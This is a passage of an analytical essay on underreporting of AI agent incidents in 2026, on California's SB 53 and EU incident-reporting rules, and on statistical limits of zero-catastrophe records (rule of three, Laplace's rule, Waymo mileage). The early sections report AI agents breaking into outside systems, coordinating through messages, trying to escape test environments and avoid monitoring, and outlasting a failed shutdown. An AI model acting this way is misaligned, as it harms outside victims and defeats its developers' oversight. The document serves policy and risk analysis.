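| Google's model enters outside companies' systems | May | Unclear | September |
| OpenAI agents breach the Medicare portal | 18 June | Unclear, but it told the agency around 10 September | 24 September |
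| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 9–13 July | Between 13 and 21 July | 16 July (the intrusion), 21 July (OpenAI's part in it) |
| An OpenAI agent in training contacts an outside chatbot | 20 September | Within 15 minutes | Late September |

Anthropic's breaches began before the attack on Hugging Face but surfaced after it. A chart by date of publication would show agents starting to break into outside systems in July and doing so increasingly often through September, while a chart by date of event would start in April. Part of the apparent surge came from companies reviewing old tests once they had a reason to.

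The evidence was often already in the companies' own records. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his staff were working through "petabytes of agent activity logs", more than anyone could read line by line. According to OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack, the agents had been leaving one another messages since May. The company also admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

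By September its monitoring had improved. When an agent in training contacted an outside chatbot on 20 September, the system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours. Better monitoring raises the number of known incidents even if agents behave no worse.

Some of the delay came after discovery. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* (2026) describes companies disclosing break-ins weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. A company may need some of that time to work out what happened and warn the victims, as Altman explained, but it also has obvious reasons to wait. The Hugging Face intrusion became public three days after it ended because the victim noticed it and chose to publish. A victim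 with fewer security staff might not have noticed the intrusion or published anything about it.

### Counting agent incidents

By November 2026, the available counts of how often AI agents had got out of control were 27, more than 80, and tens of thousands.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over its testing practices. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents but had told state investigators of more than 80. If both figures are right and count the same kind of event, the public knew of about a third of the incidents at most.

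Few measures of underreporting in AI are this direct, because both figures concern one company. But the court has not tested the allegations, and the two figures may rest on different definitions. OpenAI also made many of its disclosures after the Hugging Face attack drew attention to the problem, so the multiplier before July must have been much larger. The company may also have missed some incidents. The 80 could include cases where an agent left its test environment and did nothing further, so the figure is not a count of successful attacks on outsiders. OpenAI's spokesperson told NPR that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has identified.

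The largest number comes from the news site Axios. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models "took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic". Examples include getting around safeguards, leaving test environments, hijacking websites and trying to avoid monitoring. Mills's sources were unnamed, so outsiders cannot check the total. The sources said it could grow well beyond tens of thousands, and that most of the incidents so far are not known to have caused real-world harm.

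The Axios total measures something different from the AI Incident Database's count of 362 incidents for 2025, so the gap between them does not show that the database misses more than 98% of cases. The database includes only cases with an alleged harm or near harm. The Axios total includes both failed and successful attempts, and it mixes real use with tests in which the company deliberately tried to make the model misbehave. Mills gives the example of Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs of an experiment whose task it could not solve any other way. At that rate, 500,000 such runs would produce 7,500 escape attempts without affecting anyone outside the company.

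It is also unclear what counts as one incident. The attack on Hugging Face was one break-in, but 700 agents took part, and IBTimes UK reports that Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions. The AI Incident Database would normally record all of this under one incident number. A company searching its logs for problematic steps might count one incident, 700 or thousands, and the Axios story does not specify which.

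Still, the companies' data could be more informative than any public database, because a company knows how many times it ran each test and has a log of every run. If companies published the rate of unauthorised access per run, separately for provoked tests, ordinary tests and real use, readers could see whether agents were becoming more or less dangerous per run. The sources told Axios that companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. With that many runs, even a small rate would produce a large total, but the figure is too vague to calculate the rate.

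### What the law requires companies to report

Mandatory reporting could capture some of what companies prefer not to publish. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Developers of the most powerful models must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

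Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The break-ins that Anthropic and Meta disclosed did not trigger the law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). This is because an event must fit at least one of four descriptions in the Act's definition, which AGORA's archive copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives in full.

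| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), and death or bodily injury results | No known injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | The conduct fits, but the damage was far too small |
| Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
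| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The second description depends on how the Act defines catastrophic risk. The definition covers several kinds of conduct, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Both fit the events of July closely. But the definition also requires a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Hugging Face said that the agents had accessed five datasets belonging to customers and reported no effect on its other customer-facing models and packages.

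Only the fourth description requires no harm, and a lawyer could argue that the incident fits it. The agents got past OpenAI's controls, and the exception for tests that provoke deception may not apply because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking. But exploiting a security flaw is not obviously deception. The developer, which first decides whether to file a report, would also have to accept that the incident demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

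Supporters of SB 53 had described a broader reporting requirement. A 2025 press release from the California Senate gave "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of what companies would have to report, and did not mention deaths or injuries. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, had earlier proposed a wider one that the governor vetoed. He has since called settling for the narrower version a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

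Three of the four descriptions require death, injury or damage on an enormous scale, so the register may stay nearly empty until harm on that scale occurs. From 1 January 2027 the emergency office must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. If companies read the definition as Snow did, the first summary could contain no loss-of-control incidents for a period in which OpenAI alone admitted to more than 80. The American register of self-driving crashes avoids this problem because it also covers crashes that only damage property.

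The public will see little of what companies report. The Act exempts the reports from California's public records law, and the yearly summary will be anonymised and aggregated, with trade secrets and security-sensitive details removed. A database editor could not turn such a summary into entries. Companies must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, usually every three months. They must do so even when no one has been hurt, so officials may learn more from these summaries than from the incident register, but they are also confidential.

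The Act's definition of catastrophic risk satisfies neither side of the dispute over incident counts. CalMatters (2025) reported critics' complaints that it leaves out disinformation, environmental damage and discrimination. California's register will therefore have no record of those harms for the researchers who study them. It will also include loss-of-control cases only if they ended in death or injury, which leaves out other incidents that concern researchers worried about that risk.

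European law has a lower threshold but also starts from harm. Under Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act, an incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

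Harm to one person can be enough to make an incident "serious" under the EU AI Act. Article 73 gives providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, up to 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if someone has died and two if critical infrastructure is disrupted. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Authorities must protect confidential information in these reports. The Hugging Face incident might not qualify as serious. The 53 images from ChatGPT users that OpenAI's agents posted online might qualify more easily, as a breach of the users' right to data protection.

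New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act builds on California's law, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, too late to cover any of the events in the first table.

### Proposals to widen reporting

The Hugging Face attack persuaded OpenAI that California's law was too narrow. The company proposed amending SB 53 on 22 August, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. This requirement would have covered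 the July attack, and the word "could" means it would apply even if nobody had been hurt. But a duty to monitor would not by itself require companies to report what they found, so a company could detect every such event and tell no one unless the amendment also changed what counts as a critical safety incident.

The Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group, has drafted a voluntary scheme for reporting incidents based on what an AI system did. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would report an AI system that enters or exploits someone else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. Every break-in in the first table would qualify. However, government agencies could take part only as observers, and companies with the most to hide need not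 join. OpenAI published its own disclosure policy on 16 September, promising to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain". Two months later, California accused it of disclosing only a third of its incidents.

On 18 November California's government recommended expanding incident reporting, requiring independent testing, and creating a power to order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) cites dozens of recent cases in which models left their test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The current threshold is set by statute, so the legislature would have to change it.

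A wide duty to report could easily leave serious reports unread. If companies had to file every episode in the Axios total, and it came to 30,000 in a year, officials would receive more than 80 reports a day, most of them about failed or deliberately provoked attempts. European drug regulators had a milder form of this problem when minor complaints increased after 2012. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, lists the triage of incident information among the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. It also calls on the state to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

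The objection is much weaker against a duty to report only actual losses of control. OpenAI's figure of more than 80 would mean roughly three reports every two weeks, even if all fell within a single year, and an emergency office can read that many. Companies could report the far more numerous attempts that fail inside a test as totals every few months, together with the number of runs. This would give officials a rate, which is more useful than thousands of separate descriptions.

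### What people could have known before July 2026

The break-ins also allow a modest test of incident records against warnings. On 15 July 2026, the day before Hugging Face's announcement, someone might have asked whether AI agents were likely to break into outside organisations without being told to.

Incident databases would have been little help. They held some cases of people using AI to attack computers, such as those of large financial firms. But a database built from public reports could not have included any of the break-ins in the first table, because none of them was public. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told CBS that he thought the July attack was "the first instance of something quite autonomous doing something like that", and OpenAI called it unprecedented. Both were describing the public record, but agents built by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already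 entered outside systems. A count of zero would therefore have been inaccurate, as well as a poor guide to the following week.

Warnings were easy to find. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 (2025) that advanced AI might pose catastrophic risks through "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control". The Act's definitions describe an autonomous cyberattack and a model evading its developer's control, and they were written nearly a year before Hugging Face reported both in a single event. Bonta says in his complaint that OpenAI itself had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

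The language on both sides warrants caution. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", and he needs that to be true to win his case. A company facing a lawsuit has reason to prefer "unprecedented". Both descriptions can be true, since people can foresee an event of a kind that has never happened.

The warnings were a better guide to the break-ins than the databases were. But neither the legislators' findings nor a decade of general warnings gave a probability or a date, so nobody can check whether they were well calibrated. Someone who had expected an autonomous AI cyberattack every year for ten years would have been wrong most of the time. There is also a selection effect, because people look up old warnings about things that have happened and tend to forget the warnings that came to nothing. The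 legislators also listed biological attacks, and the events of 2026 are no evidence that those warnings are right. Nor did the break-ins confirm the scale of harm that the Act was written to prevent, since its threshold is a billion dollars and the agents that entered Hugging Face opened five customer datasets.

The count of zero was wrong on 15 July because the break-ins were small, the logs were private, and most of the victims had not noticed or had not spoken about them. These cases give good reason to doubt that a lack of public reports means nothing has quietly gone wrong inside AI companies. The same doubt doesn't extend to catastrophes, because they would be hard to hide.

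## What a record with no catastrophes can and cannot show

The databases' count of zero AI catastrophes is probably accurate. Doctors have a similar record when a new operation has gone well every time, but they still need to tell the next patient how dangerous it might be. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* describes the task as estimating the probability of an event that is "conceivably possible but has not yet occurred" in the data. Statisticians have standard methods for this, and the arithmetic is easy to apply to AI, but deciding what to count is much harder.

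### The rule of three

Suppose a surgeon has performed an operation 100 times and no patient has suffered a particular complication. That record would be unsurprising even if the true risk were 1% per operation, because the chance of 100 operations without the complication would be 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance would fall to about 5% if the risk were 3%, and to well under 1% if the risk were 5%.

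Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%. If n independent operations each carry a risk p, the chance that all of them go well is (1 − p)^n. The highest risk still compatible with the record is the one that makes this chance equal to 0.05:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented to doctors in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* After 100 operations without a complication, the upper limit on the risk is 3%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues advised surgeons to remember the rule whenever they read about a complication rate of zero. They restricted it to n above 30, because the shortcut in the last step becomes inaccurate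 for smaller numbers.

A flood or a war can begin at any moment, so a rate per year makes more sense than a probability per trial. If events occur at an average rate of λ per year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper limit of λ ≈ 3/T, and this version works even when T is small.

The limit is the highest risk that the record cannot exclude, though people often misread it as an estimate of the risk. The true risk may be a thousandth of the surgeon's 3%. The "95%" means that any risk above the limit would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time, not that the true risk has a 95% chance of lying below the limit.

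*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule as too pessimistic, especially when someone combines several of its results. Suppose an accident requires two independent safeguards to fail at once, and each has passed 100 tests. The rule gives each safeguard an upper limit of 3% on its failure rate, and multiplying the two limits gives about one in 1,100. The true figure would be that high only if both safeguards were about as bad as their records allow, which is much less likely than one of them being that bad. Multiplying five or six such limits would give a result that is close to meaningless.

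### Four years of chatbots

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so the world has had almost exactly four years of widely used chatbots. With T = 4, the upper limit is 0.75 catastrophes a year, or three every four years. At that rate, any given year would have a 53% chance of at least one. Even a 30% chance each year, which would be an extraordinary danger, is consistent with the record, because four years without a catastrophe would still occur about a quarter of the time.

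A record with no catastrophes would have to cover 300 years to show, with the same confidence, that the rate was below 1% a year, and 3,000 years to show that it was below 0.1%.

Even the limit of 0.75 a year depends on counting all four years. The models of 2022 could hold a conversation and write simple code, but they could not break into another company's computers on their own, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. If only the models of the last six months could have caused a catastrophe, T is half a year and the limit rises to 6 a year, or one every two months, which rules out almost nothing.

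Counting people or conversations produces much smaller limits, which can look more reassuring than they are. If each of ChatGPT's roughly 850 million weekly users counts as a trial, the limit is about one catastrophe per 280 million users. The table compares several ways of counting. Its figures for conversations and attempts are invented because nobody has published reliable ones.

| What counts as a trial | Amount so far | 95% upper limit |
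|---|---|---|
| A year of widespread chatbot use | 4 years | 0.75 catastrophes a year |
| A year with models as capable as the latest | 6 months | 6 a year |
| A conversation | 500 billion (invented) | 6 per trillion conversations |
| A serious attempt to make a biological weapon with a model's help | 10 (invented) | 26% per attempt |
| The same, if nobody has tried | 0 | None |

Even a limit of six catastrophes per trillion conversations allows for three next year if people hold another 500 billion conversations. That is four times the limit from counting years. The two answers differ because use has grown. Counting years assumes that 2023 was as dangerous as 2026, while counting conversations assumes that the danger grows in step with use.

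The right unit to count depends on how the harm would come about. If the concern is that ordinary advice sometimes goes badly wrong, each conversation counts as a trial, because any of them could have gone wrong. Engineering a pandemic with a model's help would require someone who wants to cause one and has the skill and materials to use that help. Hardly any of the 850 million users fit that description, so a hundred billion requests for recipes and cover letters provide no evidence about what happens when such a person tries. For an agent that escapes its developer's control, the right unit might be a run in which a capable agent had both an opportunity and some reason to escape.

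The derivation also requires independent trials, and conversations with the same model are not independent. If a model has a dangerous flaw that appears only under a condition that has not yet arisen, every conversation so far has missed it for the same reason, so a billion conversations may be little more than one test for that flaw. For such flaws, the number of different models is a better estimate of the number of trials, and it is far smaller than the number of conversations.

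### Laplace's rule and the choice of a prior

The rule of three gives a limit, but a government or an insurer usually wants a single best estimate. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised the best-known formula for producing one from an empty record. His rule of succession puts the chance that the event happens on the next trial, after n trials without it, at:

1/(n + 2)

After four empty years, that is one in six, or about 17% for the fifth.

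The rule follows from a particular starting belief. Laplace assumed that, before any data, every value of the yearly chance p between 0 and 1 was equally likely. Each value then gets a weight of (1 − p)^n, the chance that it would have produced n empty years. The weighted average of p is:

∫ p(1 − p)^n dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 2)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. With n = 0 the result is one half. Somebody who applied the rule in November 2022 would therefore have expected an AI catastrophe within a year with 50% probability, simply because they had no data.

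A starting belief of this kind is called a prior. Laplace's prior is equivalent to having already seen two imaginary years, one with a catastrophe. Other priors are equivalent to different imaginary records, and after only four real years, the estimate still depends mostly on the choice of prior.

| Prior, as an imaginary record | Estimate before any data | Estimate after four empty years |
|---|---|---|
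| 1 catastrophe in 2 years (Laplace) | 50% | 17% |
| ½ a catastrophe in 1 year (Jeffreys) | 50% | 10% |
| 1 catastrophe in 100 years | 1% | 0.96% |
| 1 catastrophe in 1,000 years | 0.1% | 0.0996% |

The first two priors are standard attempts to represent complete ignorance, the second by the statistician Harold Jeffreys, yet their estimates differ by a factor of 1.7. In the last two rows the estimate barely moves, because four years add little to a hundred or a thousand. The estimates of 17% and 0.1% use the same record, and nearly all of the difference between them comes from what was believed beforehand.

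The result of Laplace's rule also depends on how finely one divides the possibilities. The rule gives a 17% chance of "an AI catastrophe of any kind" next year. If one applies it separately to ten independent kinds, such as an engineered pandemic or a collapse of the power grid, it gives 17% for each and therefore an 84% chance of at least one. The rule ignores how plausible an event is, so it would give the same 17% for a volcanic eruption caused by a chatbot, which has also not happened in four years.

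*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* concludes that analysts should put what they know into the prior. The paper warns that supposedly neutral priors can lead to conflicting advice, and that cautious upper limits can backfire when used in a later decision. It recommends being "candid" rather than conservative. For a surgical complication, much of the necessary knowledge comes from other hospitals and similar operations. For an AI catastrophe, the prior has to come from evidence about how such an event might happen and what might stop it, which is what the two camps disagree about.

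### Does an empty record carry any information?

One can test the argument that an empty record is irrelevant to unprecedented events by comparing how well two rival hypotheses about the risk predicted what happened. This does not require settling on a prior.

Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is either 10% or 0.1%. If it is 10%, four empty years had a probability of 0.9^4, or about 66%. If it is 0.1%, they had a probability of 0.999^4, or 99.6%. Dividing the first by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 0.66. To update a belief, one multiplies the odds by this ratio:

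new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

After the four years, someone who began undecided, with odds of 1 to 1, has odds of 0.66 to 1 on the higher risk. That is a probability of about 40%, down from 50%. Their estimate of the yearly risk, averaged by how much they believe each hypothesis, has fallen from about 5% to about 4%.

The result depends on how much of the four years was relevant exposure, meaning time in which the catastrophe could actually have occurred.

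| Relevant exposure without a catastrophe | Chance of this if risk is 10% a year | Chance of this if risk is 0.1% a year | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the higher risk, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 1 | 50% |
| 6 months | 94.9% | 99.95% | 0.95 | 49% |
| 4 years | 65.6% | 99.6% | 0.66 | 40% |
| 28 years | 5.2% | 97.2% | 0.05 | 5% |

An empty record carries no information only in the first row, where the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. In every other row it is evidence of safety, and that evidence grows stronger as exposure accumulates. Someone who thinks that only this year's agents are dangerous should have lowered their estimate from 50% to 49%, so for them the claim that the record carries no information is close enough to true for most purposes. Someone who thought that the chatbots of 2023 were already dangerous should have lowered theirs by ten points.

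A record with no catastrophes is stronger evidence against higher forecasts. If the higher hypothesis had been a 50% chance every year, its probability would have fallen from 50% to about 6% after four relevant years. Anyone who said in 2022 that systems like those then in use were likely to cause a catastrophe within a year or two has been wrong, and sceptics can fairly hold that against them. The record is much weaker evidence against a forecast of 10% a year, and almost no evidence against one of 0.1%. For someone undecided between 0.1% and 0.001%, four years without a catastrophe would lower the probability of the 0.1% forecast from 50% to 49.9%.

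The record also cannot settle a disagreement between people whose initial estimates were far apart. Someone who was 90% sure of the 10% risk should now be about 86% sure, and someone who was 1% sure should now be about 0.7% sure. After updating correctly on the same evidence, they still disagree almost as much as before.

People who expect an AI catastrophe may believe that the danger begins only with some future system. The record so far then can't count against their theory. The likelihood ratio is 1, because both they and their critics expected no catastrophes yet. This position is legitimate and may well be right, but the record doesn't support it either, so it has to rest on other evidence, such as tests of what models can do. Its supporters should also specify which capabilities would make a catastrophe possible. Otherwise they can postpone the starting date after each year without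 one, and no amount of experience would count against the theory.

People who dismiss the record as irrelevant often say that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". This is true when nobody has looked, or when there has been nothing to find. If the post arrives at noon, an empty letterbox at dawn is no reason to think that a friend has not written. By evening it is some reason, and after a fortnight it is a good one. Similarly, a record with no catastrophes is evidence about their risk only once there has been relevant exposure. Before then, the likelihood ratio is 1.

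As a general principle, though, the slogan cannot be correct. If a catastrophe in the past four years would have raised someone's belief in the higher risk, its absence must lower that belief at least slightly, because the beliefs they would hold after each possible result, weighted by the chance of that result, must average to the belief they started with. In the example above, the chance of a catastrophe in four years was about 17%, averaged over the two hypotheses. A catastrophe would have raised belief in the higher risk from 50% to 99%, while no catastrophe, which had an 83% chance, lowers it to 40%. Weighted by these chances, 99% and 40% average to 50%.

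These numbers also explain why the slogan appeals to people. A single catastrophe would have nearly settled the question, but the absence of one is only weak evidence, which people can easily mistake for no evidence.

### When the system keeps changing

All of this assumes that the risk stays the same from year to year. An engineer testing light bulbs can usually rely on that, because the thousandth bulb comes off the same production line as the first. AI developers replace their models every few months, and people keep finding new uses for them.

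The rule of three also applies when the risk changes over time. The chance of a record with no catastrophes depends on the sum of the yearly rates, so four years without one limit that sum to about 3, however it is divided among the years. The limit for any single year depends on how the rate changed over those years.

| How the yearly rate has changed | Upper limit for the past year | Upper limit for next year, if the trend continues |
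|---|---|---|
| Halved each year | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Stayed constant | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Doubled each year | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Grew tenfold each year | 2.7 | 27 |

If the risk grows tenfold each year, the first three years add almost nothing, so the four-year record amounts to little more than one year of experience. If better safeguards halve the risk each year, the same record is more reassuring than it looks. The count is zero in every row, so it cannot show which row is correct.

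New capabilities are the most obvious reason to expect the risk of catastrophe to rise. A model that cannot carry out long tasks unaided cannot carry out a long attack that way either, so its years without a catastrophe are weak evidence about a successor that can. New uses can also raise the risk, even if the model stays the same. A chatbot's wrong answers can do more damage when a company connects it to the controls of a chemical plant than when people use it for search.

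Deliberate misuse is harder still to extrapolate, because attackers choose when and where to act. They can wait for a better model or look for the one company with weak safeguards. The early safe years come from a period when few capable people had tried, so they don't show what such people could do, just as a lock that has resisted thousands of passers-by idly trying the handle has not been tested against a burglar. Once one attacker succeeds, others can copy the method, so a second attack may follow much sooner than the long wait for the first would suggest.

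### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are a good test of these ideas because they already exist, their mileage is public, and the death rate for human drivers is well known. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock asked how far a driverless fleet would have to travel to demonstrate its safety. Their benchmark was the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Under the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 3 ÷ (1.09 per 100 million), or about 275 million miles, without a single death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

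That is the easiest case. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles it would take to show that a fleet was 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it existed.

| Human benchmark | Miles without an event to show the fleet is no worse | Miles to show it is 20% better |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million | 11 billion |
| 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles | 3.9 million | 161 million |
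| 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles | 1.6 million | 65 million |

In each row, the rarer the event, the longer it takes to learn anything about it. Demonstrating a 5% improvement in the death rate raises the requirement to 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before putting the cars on sale. At the time, Google's test fleet of 55 vehicles had driven about 1.3 million miles.

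Ten years later, Google's project has become Waymo, which reports driving 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. An earlier company update gave a pace of over 4 million miles a week, so the fleet must have passed the 275 million miles in July.

Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes three fatal crashes involving a Waymo. In San Francisco, an empty Waymo was in a collision of at least five vehicles. In Arizona in 2025, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo and was thrown into the road. In Dallas in August 2026, a man hit a Waymo after another car struck him, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). The Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of the crashes, but Waymo's record still includes deaths under Kalra and Paddock's benchmark, which counts every death, whoever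 caused it.

Two of those crashes happened before July. Two deaths in 271 million miles is a rate of about 0.7 per 100 million, which is lower than the human rate. But with so few deaths, the 95% upper limit is about 2.3, more than twice the human rate. With two deaths, the fleet would need about 580 million miles in total to meet Kalra and Paddock's standard. The third death raises that total to about 710 million, if nobody else dies.

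That comparison puts Waymo at a disadvantage, because the national figure counts a death once, however many vehicles were in the crash, while here each death counts in full against one fleet. Counting only deaths that a Waymo caused would give zero deaths and an upper limit of about 1.1 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human rate. But a fair comparison would then have to remove blameless drivers from the human figures as well. The blog Driverless Future argues for counting fatal crashes instead of deaths, which raises the original requirement from 275 to 291 million miles.

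The evidence on injuries is far stronger, because injuries are common enough to measure. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. It also reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death than human drivers would have had, a 95% reduction, which implies about three crashes instead of an expected 58. These are Waymo's own comparisons, but an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found something similar. It covered about 50 million driverless miles and found 81% fewer injury crashes than among human drivers, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*. The institute could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because no other company supplied its mileage.

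We can reasonably infer that a fleet with so few serious injuries also causes few deaths. That inference relies more on knowledge about crashes, such as how speed relates to injury, than on the count of deaths.

### A safe record on the wrong roads

Waymo's experience on freeways shows how quickly a change of conditions can weaken a good record. It began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025, after its cars had driven well over 100 million miles without a driver, nearly all on ordinary streets. By May 2026 its cars had driven into freeway construction zones several times, and Waymo suspended the freeway service. It recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to the freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*.

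On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless Waymos from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three of the cars had entered a closed construction site near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that these incidents came after an earlier restriction and Waymo's attempts to fix the problem.

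Waymo says that the recent construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions, and nothing in them contradicts its safety figures for city streets. The human benchmark in those figures excludes freeways. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) finds that the fleet's crash rate per million miles is still falling. But driving a mile on a quiet street in Phoenix does not test whether the car would recognise a closed freeway lane at night. Far fewer miles are relevant to that question, perhaps only those that passed a construction site.

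The cars also mishandled other conditions. Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 after several had driven past school buses with their red lights flashing, and in May 2026 it suspended service in parts of Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets. Most miles involve neither situation, so a fleet can drive a very long way before it has encountered each unusual situation often enough for its record to show how safely it handles them.

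Regulators could respond to the freeway incidents before anyone was hurt because the failures were visible and repeated. If a harm is catastrophic the first time it happens, a response that waits for repeated failures would come too late.

### The limits of software testing

Software engineers reached a similar conclusion well before driverless cars. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, argued that testing cannot demonstrate the very low failure rates that some safety-critical software needs. Suppose a program that helps fly an aircraft is allowed to fail at most once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A thousand copies running at once would still need about 342 years.

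If an engineer knows nothing about a program's failure rate and treats every possible rate as equally likely beforehand, then a program that has run for t hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. A year of flawless operation is therefore a reason to expect roughly another year, but far too little evidence to expect a hundred thousand years.

The tests also have to resemble how people will use the program, and the program has to stay the same. A repair can introduce a new fault, so strictly speaking the count should start again after each one, unless the engineers can show that the change affected nothing else. They can sometimes show this for a program small enough to inspect line by line, but nobody can yet do so for a large language model, whose behaviour depends on billions of weights. The developer may also replace the model within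 a year of its release.

Kalra and Paddock recommended supplementing road miles with simulation, mathematical modelling and tests of chosen scenarios, but warned that some uncertainty would remain. A developer can simulate a thousand freeway lane closures in an afternoon, far more than cars would encounter on the road in that time. The results are evidence about real driving only to the extent that the simulated closures resemble real ones.

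## Why long historical records understate the worst events

Four years of widespread chatbot use is too short a record to rule out much, but even far longer records can understate the worst events. Historians have compiled lists of wars that cover two thousand years, and lists of epidemics that go back even further. Where a few enormous events cause most of the harm, even two thousand years may not include one of the worst. Historical records also can't include a disaster that killed everyone, because nobody would have survived to record it.

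### When a few events cause most of the harm

Falls from ladders kill people every year, but no single fall can kill a thousand people. After a few thousand falls, further falls hardly change the average harm per fall. An epidemic can keep growing until there is no one left to infect, because each infected person can infect several others. The harm from epidemics therefore has a heavy tail, meaning that a few very large events make up much of the total.

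Statisticians often describe such a tail with a power law. If the smallest possible loss is 1, the chance that a loss is larger than x is:

x^(−α)

The number α is the tail exponent, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. If α is 1.2, doubling the size of a loss divides the chance of a loss at least that large by about 2.3, whether the size goes from 10 to 20 or from 10 million to 20 million. Under a bell curve, each doubling cuts the chance by a much larger factor than the one before, so extremely large losses almost never happen.

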